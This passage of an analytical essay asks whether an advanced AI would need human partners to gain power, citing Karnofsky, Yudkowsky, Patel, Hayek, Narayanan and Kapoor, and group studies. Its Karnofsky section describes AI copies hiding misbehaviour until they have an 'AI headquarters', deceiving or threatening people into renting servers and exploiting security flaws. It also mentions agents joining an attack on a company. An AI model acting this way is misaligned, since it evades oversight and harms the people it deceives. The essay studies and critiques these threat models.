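These results come close to the case that Grace conceded, in which a machine solves a problem that nobody else can. They don't quite reach it, because many people might have been able to find a short proof but never happened on the right idea. Even so, mathematicians had worked on the Erdős–Sós conjecture (problem 548) for more than sixty years and missed a short argument that one machine found in 20 hours.

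Each solution came from a single attempt by one main agent, and no attempt drew on the others. That agent could delegate work to subagents, but Adamczewski and Bloom do not report whether it did so in the successful attempts. In an earlier test on different conjectures, the set-up that included delegation was no more accurate than a basic agent with few tools. There is therefore no evidence that Astra needed a team, though the experiment was not designed to test this.

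Repeating the attempts had limited benefit. Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on the five problems it solved, and in none of 172 attempts on 56 others. Its four proofs of problem 126 contain three distinct arguments, so it did vary its approach. The extra attempts also found two solutions that appeared only once in three tries. But when one attempt at a problem failed, the others usually failed too, as in the earlier example of experts who think alike. This supports Soares's belief that a better mind is worth more than additional minds of the same quality, at least on problems like these.

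Astra relied on people's earlier work. Its workspace included 476,000 mathematics papers and a library of Lean proofs, and Bloom had chosen questions worth asking. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that finding the right question is often the harder part of research. Mathematics also suits a lone thinker unusually well because it needs no laboratory and a computer can confirm the answer.

The count has risen quickly. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI. Many of the solutions were among more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month.

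### From ribosomes to an industry of its own

The ribosome argument extends the case for a lone mind from mathematics to the physical world. A ribosome reads a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the order it specifies, at up to about twenty a second in bacteria. The chain folds into a protein, and proteins do much of a cell's work, such as digesting food and copying DNA. The same ribosome can make many different proteins, depending on the RNA it receives. Laboratories already make DNA to order, so someone who knew the right sequences could have molecular machines made without owning a factory.

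People mostly lack the knowledge of which sequences to order. A chain of only 100 amino acids has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or more than 10¹³⁰, and nobody could find a useful one by trying them all. In principle, a mind that understood proteins well enough could work out which ones to order. It could then order simple molecular machines, use them to build better ones, and eventually make whatever it needed without human industry. According to Arbital, a system with this ability would no longer have to bargain with anyone.

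Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* illustrates a version of this view. Humans discover that they live in a simulation run by slow, rather dim aliens, who send them pictures one bit at a time. Over many years, people work out the aliens' physics from a few frames. Later they persuade the aliens to give them internet access, solve the aliens' equivalent of protein folding, and send designs to alien laboratories. An unsuspecting alien, paid with stolen money, mixes the resulting vials. This produces tiny machines that build a second generation, which builds a third. For the aliens, this takes three days.

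The story is a better argument for speed than for a single mind. Half a billion years pass for the humans in three alien days, so they think about 60 billion times faster than the aliens. They are also a whole civilisation, in which one person in a thousand is an Einstein. They learn from the aliens' experiments and use the aliens' laboratories and labour. A mind like this would need no willing partners, but it could still need other people's work and equipment.

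Ribosomes follow instructions, but the first disputed step is whether thought alone could find the right instructions. Evolution produced ribosomes without thought, by testing enormous numbers of variants in living things over billions of years. Their existence proves that such machines are possible, but not that anyone could design them without similar trial and error.

The history of protein folding supports both sides. When Yudkowsky published his story in 2008, predicting a protein's shape from its sequence was an unsolved problem. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has since solved much of it by computation. But AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 structures that researchers had measured in laboratories over several decades. Predicting a natural protein's shape is also easier than designing a new machine that works among thousands of other molecules. A superhuman system might need far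 fewer experiments than people do, but how many fewer is still uncertain.

The next contested step is getting from useful proteins to a complete industry. Ajeya Cotra says in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* that self-sufficient AI systems would have to run mines, factories, chip plants and power stations so completely that they could maintain themselves and expand if every human died. Having well-designed proteins is very far from that unless molecular machines can replace most of these facilities, and nobody has built machines that could.

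In *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI system could use human computers, robots and DNA laboratories until it had built its own. They add that a handful of humans with no possessions eventually produced a technological civilisation, and that humans are not even very clever. As Grace points out, that took thousands of generations and billions of people. An AI system that started with today's industry would have much less to do, but until it had built its own equipment, it would depend on equipment that people own and can switch off.

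### How much room there is above humans

The main objection to this view is that extra intelligence may stop helping beyond some point, as in Grace's examples of noughts and crosses and the weather. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) lists similar obstacles that the philosopher David Chalmers had identified, including limits on how intelligent anything can be and diminishing returns to further improvement. If the tasks that matter for gaining power are like Grace's examples, a mind far more intelligent than the best human would do only a little better at them.

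Chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially, show how severe diminishing returns can be. If the errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measurements ten times as accurate would extend a useful forecast by less than a week, and measurements a million times as accurate would extend it by about 40 days. Better reasoning could remove mistakes in the forecasting model, but it could not supply missing measurements.

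In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky replies that when people hear that a limit exists, they assume it is close to what they are used to. In theory, each bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, so twenty bits could single out one possibility from about a million equally likely ones. Yudkowsky argues that human scientists come nowhere near this limit. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame.

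He doesn't claim that it would know the theory to be true. For an apple falling near the Earth, Einstein's and Newton's predictions differ by roughly one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to detect. A brilliant enough mind might think of both theories, but it would need better instruments to choose between them. The example makes a good case that such a mind could form hypotheses better than people do, but a poor case that it could test them better.

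Hutter argues that today's computers are also far from their physical limits, so turning the planet into the best possible computers would transform the world even if physics rules out infinite intelligence. But more computing power doesn't guarantee better results, as the weather example shows.

Defenders of this view can also point out that a clever agent can choose its methods. A general who can't forecast the weather six months ahead can still plan for both rain and sunshine, and a system that found no advantage in one kind of contest could turn to another. It would need a large advantage in only a few important tasks, such as persuading people, breaking into computers or designing molecules. Astra's proofs are evidence that there is room to improve on human ability in mathematics, but they provide little evidence about persuasion, where the other party can refuse to listen, or about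 biology, where a cell culture takes days to grow however fast the designer thinks.

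## The view that an AI supplies its own partners by copying itself

An AI system that needs partners might be able to use copies of itself instead of humans. Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its computers allow, and the copies could divide the work. People who hold this view agree with Grace that power comes from large groups, but they don't think this protects humanity, because the AI systems could become the larger group.

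Holden Karnofsky set out this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. He was then helping to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and he later joined the AI company Anthropic. He summarises Bostrom's case that a superintelligent system could out-plan and out-invent everyone, then sets it aside. He argues that systems no more capable than people could still defeat humanity, by which he means killing, enslaving or confining everyone.

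He asks readers to imagine a planet of highly skilled humans, about as numerous as the people on Earth, who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He argues that anyone who would worry about them should also worry about an equally large number of AI systems without bodies. He assumes that the AI systems coordinate against humanity and asks whether they would succeed, leaving the question of why they would attack for later essays.

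### From one training run to hundreds of millions of copies

Training a model takes far more computation than running it, and Karnofsky's estimate depends on this difference. He imagines that in about 2036 a company trains a system that can do any work a person can do remotely at a computer. Using a report by Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years of running time. The company could therefore use the same amount of computation again to run 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces.

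The number of copies that can run at once depends on how powerful the computers are. If the computers took a year to train the system, they could run about 300 million copies. If they took 100 days, a common length for large training runs according to the LessWrong essay *Counting AGIs*, they must be faster, so they could run about 1.2 billion.

Both of Karnofsky's inputs are very uncertain. If running a copy took ten times as much computation, which is the central estimate in Cotra's report, the computation used in training could run only 30 million copies for a year. He notes that the report's central estimates, taken together, would give a higher total than his.

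The researcher Tom Davidson used a similar method for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. According to *Counting AGIs*, he calculated that the computers that trained it could perform about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. GPT-4 needed about 10¹² operations to produce one token (a word or part of a word). The same computers could therefore produce about three million tokens a second, enough to run 300,000 copies at ten tokens a second each.

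Davidson expected this number to grow with each generation of models. Suppose the next model is ten times as large and learns from ten times as much text. Training it takes a hundred times as much computation, but producing a token takes only ten times as much, so the computers that trained it can run ten times as many copies. But the calculation estimates only the number of copies, not what each can do. GPT-4 could not do most of an employee's work, so finishing it did not give OpenAI the equivalent of 300,000 more employees.

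### How the copies might take over

Karnofsky expects the first few hundred million copies to make more copies. They could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on the computers they already had. Their advantage would then compound. He thinks they could quickly number in the billions and have their own economy at least as large as the human one.

People could stop the copies by switching off the computers they run on, so Karnofsky expects the copies to behave well until they have somewhere safe to run, which he calls an "AI headquarters". They could persuade, deceive or threaten people into renting servers for them. They could also use security flaws to make a company believe they were doing its work when they were doing their own. From there they could buy property, design weapons and build robots until people hesitated to attack them. Karnofsky compares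 this to a revolution, in which people avoid hopeless early fights and rise up when they see a chance to win together.

He does not think keeping AI scarce would be safe either. If companies ran only a few copies, an escaped system would find plenty of computing power to rent and few other AI systems competing for it. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

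Grace's argument does not rule this out, since she limited her conclusion to a small number of systems. But Karnofsky assumes that the copies could coordinate. He suggests in a footnote that they could open email accounts and write to each other, but gives no more detail. Being able to email each other would not make three hundred million people an organized force, so his argument depends on copies being much better than people at working together.

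### How many copies could run now

Karnofsky's figures come from 2022 and describe an imagined system. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* gave an estimate for computers that already existed. It put the output of GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, at about 19 trillion tokens a day, and converted this into an equivalent number of human workers in two ways.

The first method treats a person's thoughts as words. Someone thinking at 380 words a minute produces about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so GPT-5's output would equal that of 80 million people. The second method starts from software tasks that take a person an hour. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on such a task, which implies between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% chance that the true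 number lay between 400,000 and about 300 million. These estimates cover only the tasks that GPT-5 could do.

The range is very wide, but a separate calculation gives a similar result for each chip. Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimates that an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, does about two hours of expert work per hour, while Epoch AI's central estimate implies nearly five. Milkweed concludes that all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2024 could have done the work of about 8 million people, compared with roughly a billion human knowledge workers.

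AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, on 6% of its computing power. The copies would supply as much thinking time as 50 million people and lose less efficiency from working in parallel, because there would be fewer workers to coordinate. The forecast assumes that superintelligence arrives by then.

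Companies actually run fewer agents. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that, according to Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026. They made more than a billion decisions that month, or about one per agent every 80 seconds. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic did not rate any area of its research as fully autonomous. These figures don't show how much the agents worked together, since each could have been doing a separate job.

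### What copying changes in a company

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel considers how copies of an AI might work together. The essay, which he developed with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes an imagined company staffed and run entirely by AI systems that can do almost anything a person can. Patel gives this picture a 25% chance of being roughly right.

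A company of this kind would pay for training once. Suppose it costs $10 million to teach a model everything about the company's software. That is far too much to spend on one engineer, but spread over 100,000 copies it is $100 each. Patel therefore expects each copy to have an education that no employer would buy for a person, such as a doctorate in every relevant field. The company would still have to pay for each copy's computing power, and for more training when the software changed.

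The company could also put a copy of its best worker in every post. Google cannot hire a second Jeff Dean, one of its most admired engineers, but it could run a thousand copies of an equally good AI, each with the tacit knowledge that the original had acquired. Patel suggests copying whole teams that already work well together. The company would then not have to find talented people and wait for them to get used to each other. It would still have to find out who was best at each job. A copy would also start with only what the original knew, so one sent to an unfamiliar factory would have to learn how that factory worked.

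Managers' knowledge is hard to spread in a human company. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, learns about most of the company through meetings and summaries, and about 30,000 middle managers help him run it. Patel would replace these managers with copies of a single AI chief executive. The copies would already know the strategy and the reasons for it, so nobody would need to explain it to them or worry that they had misunderstood it.

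But the copies would start to differ as soon as they began work, because each would see different things. If 30,000 of them each wrote a 300-word report every day, they would produce nine million words a day, about as many as in 90 novels. Something would have to read all this and decide what mattered. Patel expects a central model to absorb what the copies learn, partly by exchanging the models' internal numbers instead of words. He predicts almost no miscommunication, which is the most speculative part of the essay. He also mentions that having to compress a thought into words, or something like them, can turn it into a useful insight, which is a reason to keep using them.

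Copies might also share the same aims, which would make a company staffed by them efficient. Human companies have what economists call a principal-agent problem. A manager may hide bad news to protect her bonus, for example, and the owners pay for audits and incentives to discourage this. Patel thinks the problem would disappear among the copies but get worse between them and the shareholders, because the copies would know everything about the business and the shareholders almost nothing. If the original had bad aims, so would every copy, and the company would have no human employees to rein them in. Shared aims also make Karnofsky's scenario dangerous.

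### When another copy adds little

Copies of one model are likely to have the same blind spots. When people estimate something independently, some guess too high and others too low, so many of their errors cancel out. If each estimate has a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two estimates have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* estimates has a typical error of σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). When the errors are independent, ρ is zero, and averaging a hundred estimates reduces the error to a tenth. Even a million copies do no better than ten independent people if ρ is 0.1, or two if ρ is 0.5.

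Shared blind spots could also help people defend themselves, since a trick that fooled one copy would probably fool the others.

A company could reduce the problem by training copies on different material or by using several models. But copies that differ more may understand each other less well and have less similar aims, so the company would lose some of the benefits Patel describes. Shared errors matter less when each copy has its own job. If 10,000 copies each translate a different document, they may all mistranslate the same idiom, but the company still gets 10,000 translations.

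Copies with the same information can still divide a search between them, because it takes time to work out what follows from that information. Two copies looking for a fault in a million lines of code can read half each, and whichever finds it can tell the other. Another objection, that such copies have nothing to tell one another, is therefore only a good reason not to ask ten of them for ten opinions. Ten colleagues can learn from a meeting because each knows something the others don't, but ten copies would bring the same facts unless the company had given them different files.

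Copies with different jobs may also have conflicting aims. If one negotiates for a buyer and another for a seller, the first tries to lower the price and the second tries to raise it. Copies can even come into conflict because they are alike, for example if each tries to get the most computing time for its own project.

Karnofsky considers a related objection, that AI systems belonging to rival companies and governments would keep each other in check. He replies that if AI systems have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate, what matters is their total strength compared with humanity's. This assumes that they would cooperate, which is the point in dispute. His comparison with revolutions is a better answer, since people who work for rival employers can still join the same uprising. AI agents have also cooperated in practice, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined in an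 attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Copies of an AI might predict each other unusually well, although a copy could also predict that the other would cheat.

### Whose computers they run on

Every copy needs computing power that somebody owns. Epoch AI's central estimate of 7 million workers assumes about 480,000 H100 chips or their equivalent. At that rate, 10,000 workers would need about 700 chips, which they might manage to hide or rent under a false name. The 300 million workers in Karnofsky's example would need about 20 million chips, five times as many as Milkweed counts worldwide at the end of 2024. Companies have installed many more since then, and better software could reduce the number needed. Still, an escaped group the size of a company could stay hidden much more easily than one the size of a nation's workforce.

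Copies might be able to pay for their own growth. Epoch AI estimates that a software engineer might earn $50 to $100 for a debugging job that GPT-5 could do for $1 to $10. A copy that charged even half as much as the engineer would have money left to rent more chips. But prices would fall if millions of copies offered the same service, and the copies would compete with everyone else for chips. In May 2026, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Unless the copies found ways to use chips more efficiently, their numbers could grow only as fast as they could obtain more chips.

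Copying AI workers also does not supply the other things they need. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the time people take to review code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. More AI programmers would only lengthen the queue of code awaiting review. Patel gives the example of General Motors copying engineers as good as Tesla's. It would still lack Tesla's self-driving software and the millions of hours of driving that the software learned from. He expects such data and intellectual property to become more valuable as labour becomes easy to copy.

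### What the view predicts

If copies make good partners, then adding instances should keep improving the results on work that divides easily, and copies should lose less time to coordination than human teams do. In a simple model of this loss, each worker loses a fraction *c* of her time for every colleague she deals with. A team of *n* does the work of *n*(1 − *c*(*n* − 1)) people working without interruption, so its output rises as *c* falls.

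| Time lost per colleague | Best team size | Work done, in uninterrupted workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 50 | about 25 |
| 0.1% | about 500 | about 250 |
| 0.01% | about 5,000 | about 2,500 |

In this model, if coordination takes copies a hundredth of the effort it takes people, copies can form useful teams a hundred times as large. Adding a copy beyond that size reduces the team's total output. Groups of AI agents could raise the limit as large organisations do, by restricting who deals with whom.

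A direct test would be to give the same large job, such as translating an archive, to teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 people and to teams of AI instances of the same sizes. If output per worker fell as quickly among the instances as among the people, copying would provide cheap labour but no advantage in cooperation. In experiments with much smaller groups, adding agents improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others.

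Patel's essay also implies a prediction that can be tested outside the laboratory. The economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because organising work internally can cost less than hiring and bargaining for each task. If AI staff make internal coordination much cheaper, companies that use them should grow larger and buy less from other firms. Patel doesn't expect one company to absorb the whole economy, because a company needs profits and losses in a real market to learn whether its plans work.

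Growth alone would be weak evidence, since a company can also grow because it has more money or fewer competitors. It would be better evidence if a company copied a successful AI team into a new industry and got similar results. If the copied team kept failing until local staff explained how things were done, that would suggest much of its earlier success had depended on people and knowledge the company could not copy.

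## The view that the knowledge and permission an AI needs are held by other people

A million copies of an AI system start with only what the original knew. If nobody told the original that a warehouse keeps a spare generator, none of the copies knows it either, and none of them may take the generator without its owner's consent. People who hold this view think that missing knowledge and permission limit an AI system more than any weakness in its reasoning does. Their argument about knowledge began before AI research, as an objection to central planning.

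### Knowledge of time and place

In the 1930s, the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run a whole economy efficiently. Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no board could have that information. Each person knows only a few of the facts about what people want and have, and people's beliefs often contradict one another. If a single mind knew all these facts, he wrote, finding the best plan would be purely a matter of logic.

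Hayek accepts that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but argues that it would lack "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper makes his living by knowing which cargo steamers are about to sail half empty. Someone else knows of an idle machine, or of surplus stock that would help if deliveries stopped. Such facts change from day to day, and many are lost when officials compile statistics that lump together things that differ in location or quality. Hayek concludes that the people on the spot must make the decisions that depend on these facts.

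His argument applies to superhuman AI because it doesn't depend on the planner being bad at logic. Greater intelligence would improve a system's logic and help it infer unrecorded facts from recorded ones, but the inference works only where the two are connected. Suppose one shop in ten has a spare generator and no record gives any clue to which. A system that guesses "no" for every shop will be right 90% of the time but will never find a generator, and thinking harder won't improve its guesses. It could find one by phoning shops, after ten calls on average, if people answered truthfully.

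Missing facts can be easy to obtain when people cooperate, and markets often make it unnecessary to obtain them. In Hayek's example, if a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for the metal, the price of tin rises and manufacturers everywhere use less of it, although hardly any of them know why. An AI system that could buy and sell would also be able to respond to the price without knowing anything about the mine. Hayek's argument is therefore strong against a system that tries to direct an entire economy but much weaker against one that only trades in it. To trade, the system would need money and people willing to deal with it, which depends more on permission than on knowledge.

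### What AI can record

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI is weakening the case against central control because it can turn local know-how into data that a head office can copy, and lets the head office process far more data than its staff could. They model a company with a head office and local managers, such as a chain of cafés, and work out who should own each café.

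A manager who knows the neighbourhood's tastes needs a café to use that knowledge, and the café is worth little without her knowledge. If she can't pass it on, owning the café gives her more reason to keep learning, because she would still have a business if she fell out with the head office. The head office gains no extra incentive from owning a café that it can't run without her. The model therefore implies that local ownership is better, and Hayek would agree.

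If AI lets the head office acquire a café manager's knowledge, the head office can own both the café and the knowledge. With two cafés, central ownership is sure to be better when λ is greater than 1 + 3α, where λ is how many times more valuable extra effort becomes when the head office runs the cafés together, and α is the share of the value of her extra effort that a manager could obtain without the head office. If she could obtain a fifth of it, central ownership is sure to be better when λ exceeds 1.6.

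A head office may also be unable to keep track of every café. If it can handle only *K* out of *N*, the condition becomes λ > (*N*/*K*)(1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)). For a chain of 100 cafés, with α still at a fifth, this gives:

| Cafés the head office can handle | λ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

With the weakest head office, central ownership is guaranteed to be better only if coordination makes effort twelve times as valuable, compared with 1.2 times for the strongest. The model treats all cafés as alike and assumes that coordinating two of them brings the same benefit as coordinating a hundred, so these figures are a more reliable guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

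Shops moved in this direction well before modern AI. In the 1980s, the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a central computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said managers were there to carry out the plan, not make it. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 its system was generating each store's orders. US retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter by 2017. Better information can't explain the whole change, because large chains also had other advantages, such as bulk discounts.

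Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three kinds of knowledge that AI can make available to a head office. Scanning and language models make old paperwork searchable. Models can learn some of experts' tacit knowledge from transcripts and other traces of their work. AI can also find patterns that no person knew, such as signs of fraud spread across a huge number of payments. AI does less well with rare cases, unusual tastes and things people notice in person, like a customer's tone of voice, though Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these gaps to shrink.

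In each of these cases, somebody first had to make a record or install a sensor. Walmart could collect sales data because it owned the tills. An AI system with no rights over the stores might be able to analyse the data better than Walmart could, but still be unable to get it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make a good case that local knowledge can move to an owner who wants it, but this doesn't show that an outsider could get it.

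The economist Avi Goldfarb doubts that head offices will benefit most from AI. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, he points out that much of a franchise's tacit knowledge, such as how to market its products and manage suppliers, is already at headquarters, while the manual spells out many of the local decisions. A café owner whose AI could do the marketing and forecasting might leave the chain. Whether head offices or franchisees gain more, AI systems would be using knowledge that people once had to supply themselves.

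### Facts that nobody knows yet

Some of the knowledge an AI might need isn't held by anyone yet, such as what a new drug does to people after ten years. Kevin Kelly, who writes about technology on his blog The Technium, argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that no mind could discover how cells age just by reading every existing paper and thinking about them, because the papers don't contain enough data. Someone has to run more experiments, which can't go faster than the cells grow. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress.

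He also considers whether a system could simulate the experiments instead. A simulation can run faster than what it represents only by leaving something out, and researchers have to test it against reality to find out whether the omission matters. A simulation that modelled every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body.

Kelly is right that intelligence can't speed up a cell, but it can reduce the number of experiments. Suppose that one of 1,024 genes causes a disease and each test takes a week. Testing the genes one at a time would take about 512 weeks on average, or nearly ten years. If a single test can cover many genes, a researcher who tests half of the remaining ones each week will find the gene responsible in ten weeks. Testing every gene separately at the same time would take only one week, but someone would have to provide a very large laboratory.

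Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science considerably and that simulations can pick out the most promising experiments. He goes too far when he says that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a particle collider, since they might notice something in old data that everyone else had missed. AlphaFold, for example, made its advances using protein structures that laboratories had already measured. Kelly's argument rules out instant answers to questions that need new data, but those answers could still come quickly if somebody lets the system use a laboratory.

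### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can keep deciding what AI systems are allowed to use. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world through people's choices. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change its surroundings, and argue that AI's effects depend more on its power. They predict that control will stay mainly with people and organisations, and that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025). Grace makes a similar point about affordances, but Narayanan and Kapoor add a theory of why AI spreads slowly.

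Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law. Creating a new language model is invention, turning it into a tool for legal research is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion. Diffusion can take a long time because it may require new habits, reorganised workplaces or changes in the law. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the disadvantages of not modernising have become obvious.

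Another of their examples shows that some delays can end quickly. Nearly a year after reasoning models first appeared, hardly any ChatGPT users were using them. Use then rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose between models automatically, so users didn't need to learn anything or reorganise their work. A better product can't modernise air traffic control so easily, because that requires many organisations to change together.

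Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and harms come when people deploy it, so people have many chances to limit what it can do. A bank might let a system prepare payments but require an employee to send them. Most optimistically, they think people can control AI systems without first giving them good values, and that this doesn't look especially hard. But developers give systems computers and tools during testing, so some risk arises before any customer can set limits.

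The *Guide* also explains why they had said little about AI systems improving themselves. They don't expect self-improvement to produce superintelligence, because a better design can't remove obstacles that lie outside the system. They also thought researchers were nowhere near self-improving AI. That judgement looks less secure now that tens of thousands of Anthropic's agents work on AI research and engineering, though under human supervision. The main claim, that self-improvement won't remove outside obstacles, doesn't depend on that judgement. They say they may eventually have to revise parts of their framework, and that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

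### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. They expect the same of persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters more for permission, because a sufficiently persuasive system could get permission by asking.

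Scott Alexander, one of the AI 2027 writers, replied that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is little reason to think they forecast nearly as well as possible. As the *Guide* reports, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends on tools and training as well as biology, and that better AI will improve people's forecasts too. This answer is fair as long as people contribute something, but a team that passes on an AI's forecasts because it can't improve them has little independent ability left.

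Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, published on LessWrong, argues that AI's gradual impact doesn't imply that AI resembles earlier technologies. This is logically right. Even if a company takes ten years to hand its purchasing over to an AI system, the system ends up in charge of purchasing. Slow adoption gives people time to notice mistakes and set rules, but it doesn't guarantee that they will keep control.

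*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the objection that bears most directly on permission. Its writer understands Narayanan to expect that AI will take over most of the decisions that Tim Cook made as head of Apple, and asks what work would be left for human minds. The writer admits that this may be a misreading. If the reading is correct, people could keep all their formal authority while AI systems made most of the choices. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an executive who delegates a decision can still overrule it. But to use that power well, she would have to be able to recognise a bad decision.

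### Why owners might invite it in

Dispersed knowledge and authority slow down anyone who has to ask for each fact and permission. They hinder an AI system much less if business owners have invited it in, and competition gives owners a reason to do so. Suppose a supermarket chain keeps $2 of every $100 in sales as profit. If an AI system manages its stock and cuts its costs by 1%, the chain saves 98 cents on every $100 of sales, and its profit rises by almost half. If its rivals do this first and lower their prices by the same amount, the chain has to match them without having saved anything, and it loses almost half its profit.

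An air traffic authority has no competitors, which may help explain its old equipment. Armies do have rivals, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that drones in combat may have to respond within milliseconds, too quickly to wait for a distant controller. Hayek wanted the person on the spot to decide, but here a machine would be the one deciding on the spot. Laws can limit such delegation even when it would be efficient, for instance by requiring a licensed doctor or pilot.

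*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) criticises writers who expect advanced AI to dissolve human institutions. But AI could gain influence inside institutions that survive. A ministry might keep its minister, staff and legal powers while an AI system drafted nearly every decision the minister signed.

People usually limit the access they give an AI system. A system that orders a supermarket's stock doesn't need access to the supermarket's bank accounts, and the owner can replace it with another system. Replacing it with people may become harder over time, because store managers who have followed a computer's instructions for ten years may no longer know how to plan a day's baking.

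*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a similar loss for a whole society. When people work to understand their own situation, they also add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. If AI agents give them good enough advice, they make less effort and add less. *AI and Collective Knowledge* (Stone Center, 2026), a summary of the work, warns that useful general knowledge could gradually disappear. This result comes from a theoretical model, not a measurement. If the model is right, people could depend more on AI systems while producing less of the knowledge those systems need.

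Each invitation also gives a system access to only one owner's knowledge. A system can't learn how to run a power station from a bakery chain's data. But thousands of companies may use copies of the same model, and together those copies could have access to a large share of the scattered facts that Hayek thought no single mind could hold. Security measures and contracts can keep each customer's data separate. The copies would have to get around these barriers to combine their information, unless the AI company removed the barriers by training its next model on all the data the copies had processed.

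## What human groups achieve that their best members cannot

A group can do better than its best member in two ways. Its members may think better together than any of them does alone, or the group may do something that no single mind can do however clever it is, such as work in two places at once. A sufficiently superhuman system could manage without partners if groups succeed mainly through better thinking, but it would still need them if groups succeed mainly by being in several places.

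### Groups against their best members

Psychologists usually compare a group with the same number of people working separately. Both have the same hours of labour and the same chance of including somebody clever. If three people working together do better than the best of three working alone, the improvement must come from working together.

Laughlin and colleagues (2006), in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, asked 760 students to break a code in which ten letters stood for ten numbers (the sample size is from ScienceBlog's *groups perform better than the best individuals at solving complex problems*). On each turn, a student or a group proposed a sum in letters, received the answer in letters, guessed at the code and learned whether the guess was right. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer turns than the best of the same number of individuals.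 Pairs did no better than two people working separately, and groups of four or five did no better than groups of three, as Scientific American noted. Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, also found that groups of three outperformed the best individuals on such problems.

The larger groups proposed more complicated sums, which can reveal more at once. For example, if ten letters stand for the digits 0 to 9, they add up to 45, so asking for the sum of all ten reveals in one turn which letters mean 4 and 5. Only one member has to think of this, as long as the others can see that it works. Laughlin attributed the groups' success to their ability to find correct answers, reject wrong ones and process information. A better thinker could do all of that alone, and someone who already knew to ask for the full sum would gain little from a group.

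Working in a group also helps more on complicated tasks. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) asked people to assign students to rooms. Each student valued each room differently, and the assignments had to follow rules, such as keeping two particular students apart. A simple problem had six students, four rooms and two rules, while a complicated one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules.

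All 1,200 participants first worked alone, which measured each person's skill. The researchers then randomly assigned 828 of them to work on five more problems, either alone or in groups of three. Group members could chat by text and move different students at the same time. The final comparison covered 196 groups and 234 individuals. For each group, the researchers drew three people from those working alone and picked the one who had done best in the earlier round.

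Groups scored slightly higher than a randomly chosen individual and slightly lower than the highest-scoring one. On the most complicated problems, they worked as fast as the fastest individual and had a higher score per minute than the most efficient one. On simple problems, they were considerably less efficient than the best individuals.

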